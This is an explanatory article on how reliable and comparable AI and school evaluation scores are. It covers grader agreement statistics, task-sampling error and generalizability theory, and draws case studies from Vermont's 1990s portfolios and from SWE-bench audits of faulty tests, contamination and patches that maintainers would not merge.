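# Measuring AI on open-ended tasks and on standardised benchmarks: how reliable and comparable the scores are

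## What makes a score of open-ended work reliable and comparable

Developers, governments and independent testers evaluate AI systems to find out what the systems can do and whether they behave safely. In a standardised benchmark suite, every system receives the same fixed set of items under the same conditions, and all are scored by one rule. An open-ended task, such as writing a report, repairing a piece of software or talking with a worried patient, has many acceptable results, so somebody has to judge how good the result is. People use scores from both kinds of test to rank systems, follow progress from year to year and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Schools faced the question of how far scores can support such uses long before AI laboratories did, and much of the vocabulary comes from educational testing.

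Open-ended work can't be marked against a single correct answer written in advance, as a multiple-choice question can. If a question asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, its author already knows that the answer is nitrogen, so a machine can mark it, and human markers will agree unless one of them makes a slip. But suppose a town council commissions a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. One consultant recommends replacing them at once because of fuel costs, and another recommends waiting five years because the depot's grid connection is too weak. These reports could both be excellent, while a third that gets every figure right is useless because it never makes a recommendation.

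The outcome of a piece of work does not supply an answer key either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, gives the example of court briefs, where a strong brief may lose because the facts are bad and a weak one may win because the law plainly favours its side.

### Four ways of scoring

An automatic check is a program that inspects the result, for example by running repaired software against a set of tests or looking for the right total in a spreadsheet. It takes little effort to repeat and applies the same rule each time, but it covers only the qualities that someone could express in code. For the bus report, it could confirm little beyond whether the costs add up.

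A rubric is a written list of criteria. A person grading with one scores each criterion separately, then adds up the points. In BigLaw Bench, a private collection of law-firm tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, the rubrics award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented facts or irrelevant material. The separate scores show where a piece of work gained or lost points. But the rubric's author has to anticipate what will make a piece of work good, and a grader's general impression can still influence the score for each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect.

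In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two pieces of work or declares a tie. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone. A statistician can fit a scale to many such choices, and Elo ratings are the best-known scale of this kind. The scale is only relative, so a report can win a comparison and still be bad.

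Holistic judgement is one overall verdict without separate criteria, such as a grade of B plus or a client's "we would have paid for this". It is quick and lets the grader consider anything they notice, but it doesn't record the reasons for the verdict. Testing professionals contrast it with "analytic scoring", which the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as judging each dimension of a performance separately.

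A score can cover several pieces of work as well as a single one. In the 1990s, for example, Vermont's schools scored pupils on portfolios, which are collections of a person's work gathered over time by set rules. The scorer can also be a model judge, an AI model that takes the place of a human grader and scores work by rubric, by comparison or by a single rating. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that model judges have become the dominant automatic way of evaluating what language models write.

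Evaluators rarely justify their choice among these methods, and it is hard to test which works best, because each method amounts to its own definition of quality. Yang and colleagues addressed this by setting the intended quality of the answers in advance. They had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks under instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision and analytical depth. Then 51 practising lawyers graded the answers, using rubrics on some tasks and pairwise comparisons on others. When the researchers pooled the judgements on each task, the rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended rankings, while those from rubrics had 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

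The gap is much smaller for single judgements. Lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, and rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Individual comparisons were therefore wrong about a third of the time, and it took about 17 for each pair of quality levels to produce a nearly correct order. The better answers also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. They do not call this a bias outright, since careful legal work is often long. There is also evidence that the rubric itself is not the problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study of US exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.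 Comparison seems better for ranking work, but it is a poor way to find out what is wrong with a piece or whether even the winner is good enough to use.

### Reliability, validity and comparability

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other graders, other tasks or another run. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. If two graders scored the bus reports by counting their pages, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would be worthless as a measure of useful advice. A score that changes with every new grader cannot support much of a conclusion either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, accordingly treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

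Validity is a property of how a score is used, not of the test itself. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's code of practice in the United States, rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A model's score on a suite of medical exam questions may well support the conclusion that it knows medical facts, but concluding that it gives patients good advice requires separate evidence.

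Two scores from different systems, dates or evaluators are comparable if they mean the same thing. Berman, Haertel and Pellegrino (2020), in the *Introduction* to a National Academy of Education volume on school tests, distinguish comparability from the other two properties by which test takers a problem affects. Random imprecision, and a mismatch between the skills a test covers and the skills people care about, affect all test takers alike on average. A comparability problem raises or lowers only some test takers' scores, and a larger test does not average it away.

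AI scores can fail to be comparable across systems, over time or across evaluators. Comparisons across systems fail when one model has a better scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts), or when graders favour one model's polished style. Over time, tasks can leak into the training data of new models, graders come to expect more, and a company may withdraw the model that served as judge. Evaluators can guard against some of this with an anchor, a system or human reference whose rating they hold fixed so that the scale keeps its meaning. Comparisons across evaluators fail when two organisations use the same tasks with different time limits, instructions or graders, but publish figures that look interchangeable.

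Giving everyone the same items reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. In 2010, 44 US states and the District of Columbia joined groups that were to build common school tests. From the start, people questioned whether scores were comparable between pupils who worked on paper and on a computer, used different devices, or took the test on different dates. Berman and colleagues accept that perfect comparability is unattainable and argue that the degree needed depends on the decision at stake. For example, a change that raises every system's score by five points does not affect their ranking, but it can change which models are barred from release if the rule is that none may score above 60.

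### Agreement between graders

The usual first check on reliability is to have two graders mark the same work and count how often they agree. This count can be very misleading. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark two batches of 100 reports as pass or fail, one of mixed quality and one in which nearly every report is good.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the report | 45 | 89 |
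| Both fail it | 45 | 1 |
| Only Ana passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

They agree on 90 reports both times. But two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

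kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader passes a report. In the mixed batch, Ana and Ben each pass half the reports, so random verdicts at that rate would agree on a pass 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and on a fail another 25%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the mostly good batch, each grader passes 94 reports, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which reports should fail. Of the 11 reports that at least one grader failed, both failed only one.

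This also happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, discuss two veterinary specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all the dogs. When the researchers rearranged the figures so that passes and fails were about equally common, keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can even be negative when all the agreement falls in one category, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

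Verbal labels for kappa help only a little. The dogs' kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on another, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. They also warn against comparing kappas between studies when the outcome is common in one and rare in the other. Readers therefore need the pass rate alongside both agreement figures. This matters most in safety testing, where the failures of concern may be rare and two graders can agree on 95% of cases without ever agreeing on a failure.

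### The error that comes from the choice of tasks

Even graders who never disagreed would leave a score uncertain, because the tasks are themselves a sample. National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) made the point about school tests: a pupil who took an equivalent test on another day would be unlikely to get the same score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, carries the idea over to AI by treating the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a system passes a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of its pass rate (roughly, the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate on the whole pool) is

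√(p(1−p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/220) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, with 220 tasks, and 0.9 points with 3,000. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 57% on 220 tasks, and about 48% to 52% on 3,000. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is easy with multiple-choice questions but very expensive when each task is a week of professional work.

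More graders per task do not reduce this error. If ten people grade each of the 220 reports and always agree, the evaluator has 2,200 verdicts, but n is still 220 because the system has done only 220 jobs. Where graders disagree, averaging their verdicts removes some of their noise, but not the error that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen. Miller makes the same distinction for repeated attempts by the model, which reduce the variation within a question but not the variation between questions. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, unlimited repetition would remove at most two-thirds of the variance. On 220 tasks, that would reduce the error from 3.4 points to 1.9. Extra graders help less than extra attempts because they only reread the same work. Extra model judges may help even less, because their mistakes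 tend to coincide. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel of them can be worth only a few independent votes.

This favours spending a fixed budget on more tasks with fewer graders for each, except on questions where people sincerely disagree, such as what is unsafe or offensive, because a handful of graders is a small sample of those views. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety. Under one measure, the best number of graders per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each grader's habits across items.

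The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but questions about the same document are not. On DROP, a reading-comprehension suite with several questions per document, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions, which is what most claims about a model's abilities refer to. The margin of error is smaller for the exact questions because it leaves out the uncertainty from how they were selected. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider pool.

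All of this also applies to standardised suites, though their developers have often ignored it. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two systems attempt the same tasks, an analyst can compare them task by task without further testing. This removes some of the chance variation, because both tend to do badly on the same tasks. For two systems near 50% on 220 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is 4.8 points if the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, and 3.4 if the task scores have a correlation of 0.5. Either way, a five-point lead is within the noise, even though it looks like a clear win in a league table.

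## Vermont's school portfolios and the effect of which tasks are sampled

In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had high school teachers mark the same English examination scripts. The marks for one script could differ by 30 to 40 points, according to *What We Know About Grading*, a survey of research. Mathematics marks varied even more widely, although Starch and Elliott had expected them to be more consistent, according to Meadows and Billington's review of marking studies. Starch and Elliott put this down partly to some teachers penalising untidiness that others ignored. Another early study described in *What We Know About Grading* traced such disagreement to teachers giving different weight to content and form, and being unable to tell apart pieces of nearly equal merit. It found that differences between schools' standards had no influence.

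These teachers were all marking the same script. Vermont gave its teachers a harder job in the 1991–92 school year, when it became the first US state to build its statewide testing around portfolios. The education commissioner, Richard Mills, and the policy director, Ross Brewer, wanted the programme to produce useful information about pupils and improve teaching. They hoped to avoid the distortions that conventional tests seemed to have caused in other states, so they let schools decide what work pupils did.

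Pupils in the fourth and eighth grades, aged about 10 and 14, kept portfolios in mathematics and writing. In mathematics, each pupil submitted five to seven "best pieces". One suggested puzzle was to time an egg for 15 minutes with a 7-minute and an 11-minute hourglass. Volunteer teachers scored every piece from 1 to 4 on seven dimensions, four for problem solving and three for communication, so a single grader gave each portfolio 35 to 49 scores. Education Week (1992) reported that only 150 teachers had volunteered to score mathematics portfolios, though the state had hoped for 300. In writing, the pupil chose one best piece, and graders scored it and the rest of the portfolio separately on five dimensions, such as organisation and voice. The pupil's own teacher graded first, and a second teacher regraded a sample.

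### How far the graders agreed

Daniel Koretz led a team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that evaluated the programme from 1990. The team correlated the scores that two graders gave to the same work. In the table, a single score is for one piece on one dimension (in writing, the best piece), and a total score is the average of all the scores a grader gave to a portfolio.

| | Single score, 1992 | Single score, 1993 | Total score, 1992 | Total score, 1993 |
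|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The 1992 figures are very low, and simple percentages of agreement hid how low they were. On one mathematics dimension, which rewarded pupils for taking a problem beyond its solution, two graders gave eighth-grade pieces the same score 86% of the time. But almost every piece got a 1, and chance alone would have produced 81%, as Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) showed in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?*

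The separate dimensions added little, apparently because of a strong halo effect. In fourth-grade writing, a grader's score for a piece on one dimension accounted for about 32% of the variation in that grader's scores on another, while a different grader's score for the same piece on the same dimension accounted for only 12%.

Vermont also ran a standardised writing test, in which all pupils in a grade answered the same essay question. Graders hired by a contractor scored the essays on the same five dimensions as the portfolios, and their total scores correlated at 0.87 in fourth grade and 0.82 in eighth. A portfolio contains several pieces, so chance errors should have averaged out more than in a single essay. Koretz and colleagues suspected that graders agreed more on the essays because the question was the same for everyone, so trainers could show them in advance what good and bad answers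 looked like. The essay and portfolio graders also had different backgrounds and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Koretz told Rothman (1992), a reporter, that the low agreement between graders made the scores essentially meaningless, and RAND advised the state to publish nothing below the state level. Statewide averages were still reliable because individual errors largely cancel out over many pupils. Fourth-graders averaged 2.3 for their use of mathematical representations, for example, with a margin of error of only 0.05. But Vermont had also planned to publish the proportion of pupils at each score, and those figures were biased because unreliable scoring puts too many pupils at the extremes. In *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1993), Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues estimated that 3% of fourth-graders deserved the lowest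 score for presentation, whereas 9% had received it. School averages were unusable too, but mainly because many Vermont schools are tiny, which perfect agreement between graders would not have solved.

For 1993 the state brought all its graders to one site for five days. Twice a day they scored pieces that already had an agreed score and then discussed their mistakes. Scoring became much more reliable in mathematics but hardly at all in writing, which suggests that training was only part of the problem. The writing rubric was obviously flawed, because the points on its scale ran from "rarely" to "extensively" while the descriptions under them were mostly about quality. RAND had also heard that many writing teachers had been told in training that a score within one point was close enough, although on a four-point scale even random scores will often be that close.

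Even the better mathematics scores were of limited use for comparing supervisory unions, which are administrative groups of neighbouring school districts. Vermont wanted to publish an average for each union, based on about 30 portfolios. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993) found in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* that 54 of the 58 fourth-grade averages fell between 2.0 and 2.3. On their more cautious estimate of the error, only five unions differed from the state average by more than chance would explain.

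### Different pieces and different help

Even if graders had agreed completely, they would have been comparing pupils on very different tasks. When RAND examined 100 mathematics portfolios from six classrooms, it counted 154 different tasks. No class had a task that appeared in all its portfolios, and classes in the same grade had almost no tasks in common. A grader might have to decide whether one pupil's hourglass puzzle was better than another's survey of car exhaust, using a rubric general enough to fit both. An easy task could also limit what a pupil could show, however well the pupil did it.

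The conditions varied as much as the tasks. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports a 1993 questionnaire in which about 70% of fourth-grade mathematics teachers said they banned help from parents and other outsiders on best pieces, while the rest allowed at least some. In roughly 17% of classrooms pupils did not revise their work at all, and in another 15% they spent more than a full lesson revising a single piece. About a fifth of fourth-grade teachers let pupils choose their best pieces alone, and nearly as many shared the choice equally with them. Only about 20% of teachers required pupils to acknowledge the help they had received, so graders usually could not tell how much of the work was the pupil's own.

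Having a second person grade the portfolios can't correct for differences in how classes prepare them. If one class must revise everything and another may revise nothing, both graders see polished work from the first class and unpolished work from the second.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates the error from graders and the error from tasks in the same analysis.

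Suppose that 200 pupils all do the same five science tasks and that the same three graders score everything. Each pupil then has 15 scores, and an analyst can divide the variation among all the scores into parts:

- P is the variance between pupils in their average over all tasks and graders. It is what the tester wants to measure.
- PT is the variance that arises because pupils are good at different tasks. Maya may do well with electrical circuits and badly with insects, while Tom does the reverse.
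- PR is the variance that arises because a grader favours particular pupils, whatever the task. One grader might like Maya's terse style more than the others do.
- E is everything left over, including a grader's odd reaction to one pupil's work on one task, and plain slips.

Some tasks are also harder for every pupil, and some graders are stricter with every pupil. When all pupils do the same tasks and have the same graders, these differences don't change the ranking, so they can be left out of the formula.

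If a pupil's final score is the average over t tasks and r graders, averaging shrinks each kind of error by the number of things that go into the average:

reliability = P / (P + PT/t + PR/r + E/(t·r))

The result is roughly the correlation to expect between the two sets of scores if the same pupils were tested again with different tasks and graders. The example below uses the invented values P = 0.30, PT = 0.50, PR = 0.02 and E = 0.18.

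| Tasks | Graders | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.18) | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.007 + 0.06) | 0.35 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.002 + 0.018) | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.018) | 0.77 |

The last two rows both use ten gradings. Using all ten on one task barely raises the reliability, because PT stays at 0.50 however many people grade the work. Even with unlimited graders, the reliability would only reach 0.38. The reliability of an AI evaluation built on a single long task is limited in the same way if systems, like pupils, are good at different things.

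The size of PT has to be found by experiment. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) had 186 fifth- and sixth-graders do three practical science tasks. The pupils measured how much water different paper towels absorbed, worked out which electrical components were inside sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry and light or dark surroundings. Most of the measurement error came from the choice of tasks, because a pupil's performance changed markedly from one to the next. The journal version, by Shavelson, Baxter and Gao, found the same for the scores of whole schools and concluded that reliable measurement requires many tasks. It also found that pupils' scores depended on the method of testing.

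Pupils normally do each task only once, so if Maya fails the insect task on Tuesday, the data can't show whether she is bad at such tasks or just had a bad hour. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up by Shavelson and others, acknowledges that Cronbach and three colleagues raised this objection in 1997. It matters most when someone wants to list what Maya can and can't do. For her overall score, more tasks are still a sensible remedy, because they average out bad hours as well as gaps in skill, especially if she does them on different days.

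Adding more tasks makes testing much longer, though. In *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (1995), Linn, Burton and colleagues estimated that a dependable score might take as many as 9 to 17 long tasks. Each task took one to three hours, so a pupil could face 9 to 51 hours of testing.

RAND applied the same theory to Vermont. For a typical mathematics dimension in fourth grade in 1993, differences between pupils made up only 15% of the variance. Differences between the pieces in a pupil's own portfolio made up 31%, and this included differences in difficulty, since pupils had done different tasks. Graders' favouring of particular pupils accounted for 5%, and general strictness or leniency for 2%. The strictness counts here because each grader saw only some of the portfolios, so a lenient one helped only some pupils. The remaining 47% was leftover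 error. With seven pieces and one grader the reliability is therefore

15 / (15 + 2 + 5 + 31/7 + 47/7) = 0.45

Doubling the number of pieces would have raised this reliability to 0.54, and using two graders instead of one would have raised it to 0.56. Both are well below the 0.90 that testers usually want before they report results for individual pupils. Total scores were more reliable, but reaching even 0.85 would have required more than 25 pieces per portfolio and at least two graders for each piece, which amounts to over three hours of grading per pupil.

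A correlation between graders can also overstate a test's reliability. Two graders' total scores for the same fourth-grade mathematics portfolio had a correlation of 0.72. Koretz and colleagues estimated that the correlation would have been 0.63 if the two graders had scored different portfolios by the same pupil.

In the 1993 writing portfolios, by contrast, graders' differing views of particular pupils accounted for 13% to 16% of the variance in scores, while differences between the best piece and the rest accounted for only 8% to 10%. The comparison with mathematics is rough, because graders scored the rest together, which hides any variation among those pieces. Still, tasks are not always the larger problem, and where graders disagree as much as Vermont's writing teachers did, an evaluator has to deal with that as well.

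### What the portfolios did for teaching

The programme looks much better as a way of changing classroom teaching. In 1993, 83% of fourth-grade mathematics teachers said that they spent more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios, and 89% said that they spent more on writing about mathematics. More than 80% of teachers in the 1992 survey had changed their opinion of pupils' mathematical ability because of portfolio work, usually by a small amount. This is the best evidence that portfolios show something that ordinary assignments miss. A short test does not let a pupil try an approach, abandon it, revise the result and explain the reasoning. Nearly half of the principals RAND interviewed in 1992 said that their schools used portfolios beyond the required grades and subjects, and more than 70% said so in 1993.

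All of this comes from what teachers and principals reported, and RAND did not measure whether pupils learned more. Only about half of the teachers thought their pupils were learning mathematics better because of portfolios, and 40% saw no difference. Most teachers had cut the time they spent on computation to make room for portfolios, and many complained about the hours that portfolios took.

The portfolio scores also may not have measured what they were meant to. Mathematics portfolio scores should have been more closely related to scores on the state's mathematics test than to scores on its writing test, but they mostly were not. RAND treated this finding as exploratory because it first had to correct for so much grader error.

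Some of the measurement problems came from good teaching. A sensible teacher gives a struggling pupil more help and lets a confident one work alone, which makes their portfolios impossible to compare fairly. Vermont also let every willing teacher grade, because grading taught them what to look for, although a small, highly trained group would have been more consistent. RAND concluded in *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) that the programme had so far largely failed to provide high-quality data about pupils but had shown promising effects on teaching. Principals had taken a similar view in 1993, when more than half of the 76 called portfolios useful for assessment inside the school but only one clearly supported using them to compare schools. The evidence seems to support this view, but it means that a state that wants comparisons needs a separate test.

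### Comparative judgement in schools

Another way to deal with inconsistent marks is to have judges compare pieces of work instead of marking them. Thurstone observed that people compare things more reliably than they rate them. In the 1990s, researchers applied this to British exams by asking judges to compare scripts from different exams to see whether the standards matched. Alastair Pollitt, who had worked on such studies, proposed in 2004 that comparison should replace marking altogether. In this method, called comparative judgement, many teachers compare pupils' essays in pairs, and a scale fitted to their choices replaces marks. A strict teacher and a lenient one can choose the same essay as the better of two, so differences in strictness don't affect the scale.

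Pollitt later developed an adaptive version, in which software uses the results so far to pair pieces of similar standing, so that judges spend their time on close contests rather than obvious ones. Trials with pupils' writing and design portfolios gave reliability coefficients above 0.9, far higher than anything in Vermont. But these coefficients compare the spread of the finished scale with the model's estimate of its error, whereas RAND's Vermont figures were correlations between the scores of separate graders.

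In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, argued that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient. In Bramley's simulations, even random choices could produce a scale that looked reliable. If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the software then pairs it mostly with other early winners. It is rarely compared with the essays ranked below it, so few later results can correct the mistake, and the model counts the gap as a real difference. Pollitt disputed how large the effect is under the pairing rules used in practice. Evaluators don't need to settle that dispute if they pair work at random, or if they have two separate panels judge the same pieces and correlate the two scales. A high correlation would still apply only to the pieces the panels judged.

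## SWE-bench, where code passes the tests but maintainers may reject it

A program can grade computer code by running it and checking what it does, which avoids the disagreements that Vermont's teachers often had over the same piece of work. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark built on this idea, and scores on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

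### How an item works

An open-source project keeps its code and a history of every change in a public repository. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the code.

SWE-bench uses issues that people had already fixed in 12 Python projects. In one issue, a user of the web framework Django reported that its check on new usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end. The fix changed the last symbol in two patterns that usernames have to match. To turn such a fix into a test item, the builders restored the repository to its state before the fix. An AI system gets this old code and the text of the issue, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

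The system does not see the tests that will score the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass before and after the fix, so if one fails, the patch has broken something else. A patch has to pass every test to count as a solution, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Once an item exists, scoring another model on it takes little more than computing time, and nobody has to read the patches. The same patch should get the same result each time, although some tests in the original suite failed for irrelevant reasons, such as the version of Python on the machine. Other tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

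### What reviewers found in patches that passed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found in a randomised trial that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, which was hard to reconcile with high scores on coding benchmarks. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, examined whether the scoring could explain the difference, using 18 issues from the same trial. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Each had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR gave the issues to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and ran the original developers' tests on its patches.

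The patches passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read or maintain, and one did not do its main job correctly. Apart from that last problem, the faults were about as common in these four as in the 11 patches that had failed, so passing the tests was little indication of whether a patch had them.

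The model's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue. The sample of four passing patches is very small. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, about one such sample in 16 would contain none. The reviewers were also METR staff standing in for the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the patches.

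METR dealt with both weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches, covering 95 of the suite's 500 items. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, four by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had instructed the models to write any. All four passing patches in the earlier study had lacked tests.

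Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over details on which maintainers differ. METR treated 68% as the highest rate a model could fairly be expected to reach and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

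After this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The unadjusted gap was 35 points.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Dividing the model's 34% by those two rates gives 62% and 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject some good patches but never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a 34% acceptance rate would mean about 41% of the model's patches were good, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41.

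Maintainers rejected some patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. More seriously, they rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the reported problem, even though these patches had passed every test. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches may no longer hold for current models.

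### Faulty items and remembered answers

Tests can also fail correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 items in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the items.

The most common fault was a test that only one way of writing the solution could pass. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the issue didn't mention, so they would crash on a working solution that used any other name. Other tests checked for features the issue didn't describe. One original patch had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The item described only one of them, but its tests checked for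 all three fixes.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 items OpenAI audited, which it picked because they were hard for a strong model. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited items. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated a fault rate of only 5% to 10%. If no system could pass the 82 faulty items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

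METR found far fewer wrongly failed patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 items, and found only one item where the tests had failed a valid patch. This may conflict with OpenAI's count less than it seems to, because a patch for a faulty item can also be wrong for other reasons, and METR did not choose the 27 items at random. Still, correcting all the faulty tests might raise models' scores by less than OpenAI's count suggests.

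SWE-bench's items and their human fixes are also public, so both can easily end up in models' training data. OpenAI checked for this contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each item over 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the new patterns for the Django username item, and the line numbers where they belonged, when given only the item's identifier.

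A model's ability to recite some answers does not show how many points it gained from them, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the 500-item suite. The tests for one item required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue had not asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. Contamination is therefore especially harmful when the tests are faulty, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a more capable model that has never seen it would fail.

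OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder suite that uses private code and public code whose licences make companies less likely to train on it. OpenAI then audited that suite too. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious, and five engineers examined each one and judged 249 to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the items are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

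By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound item and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed broken items worth at least 10 points. Some of these probably had tests that were too lax, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the suite. The model could have passed others from memory or by a lucky guess.

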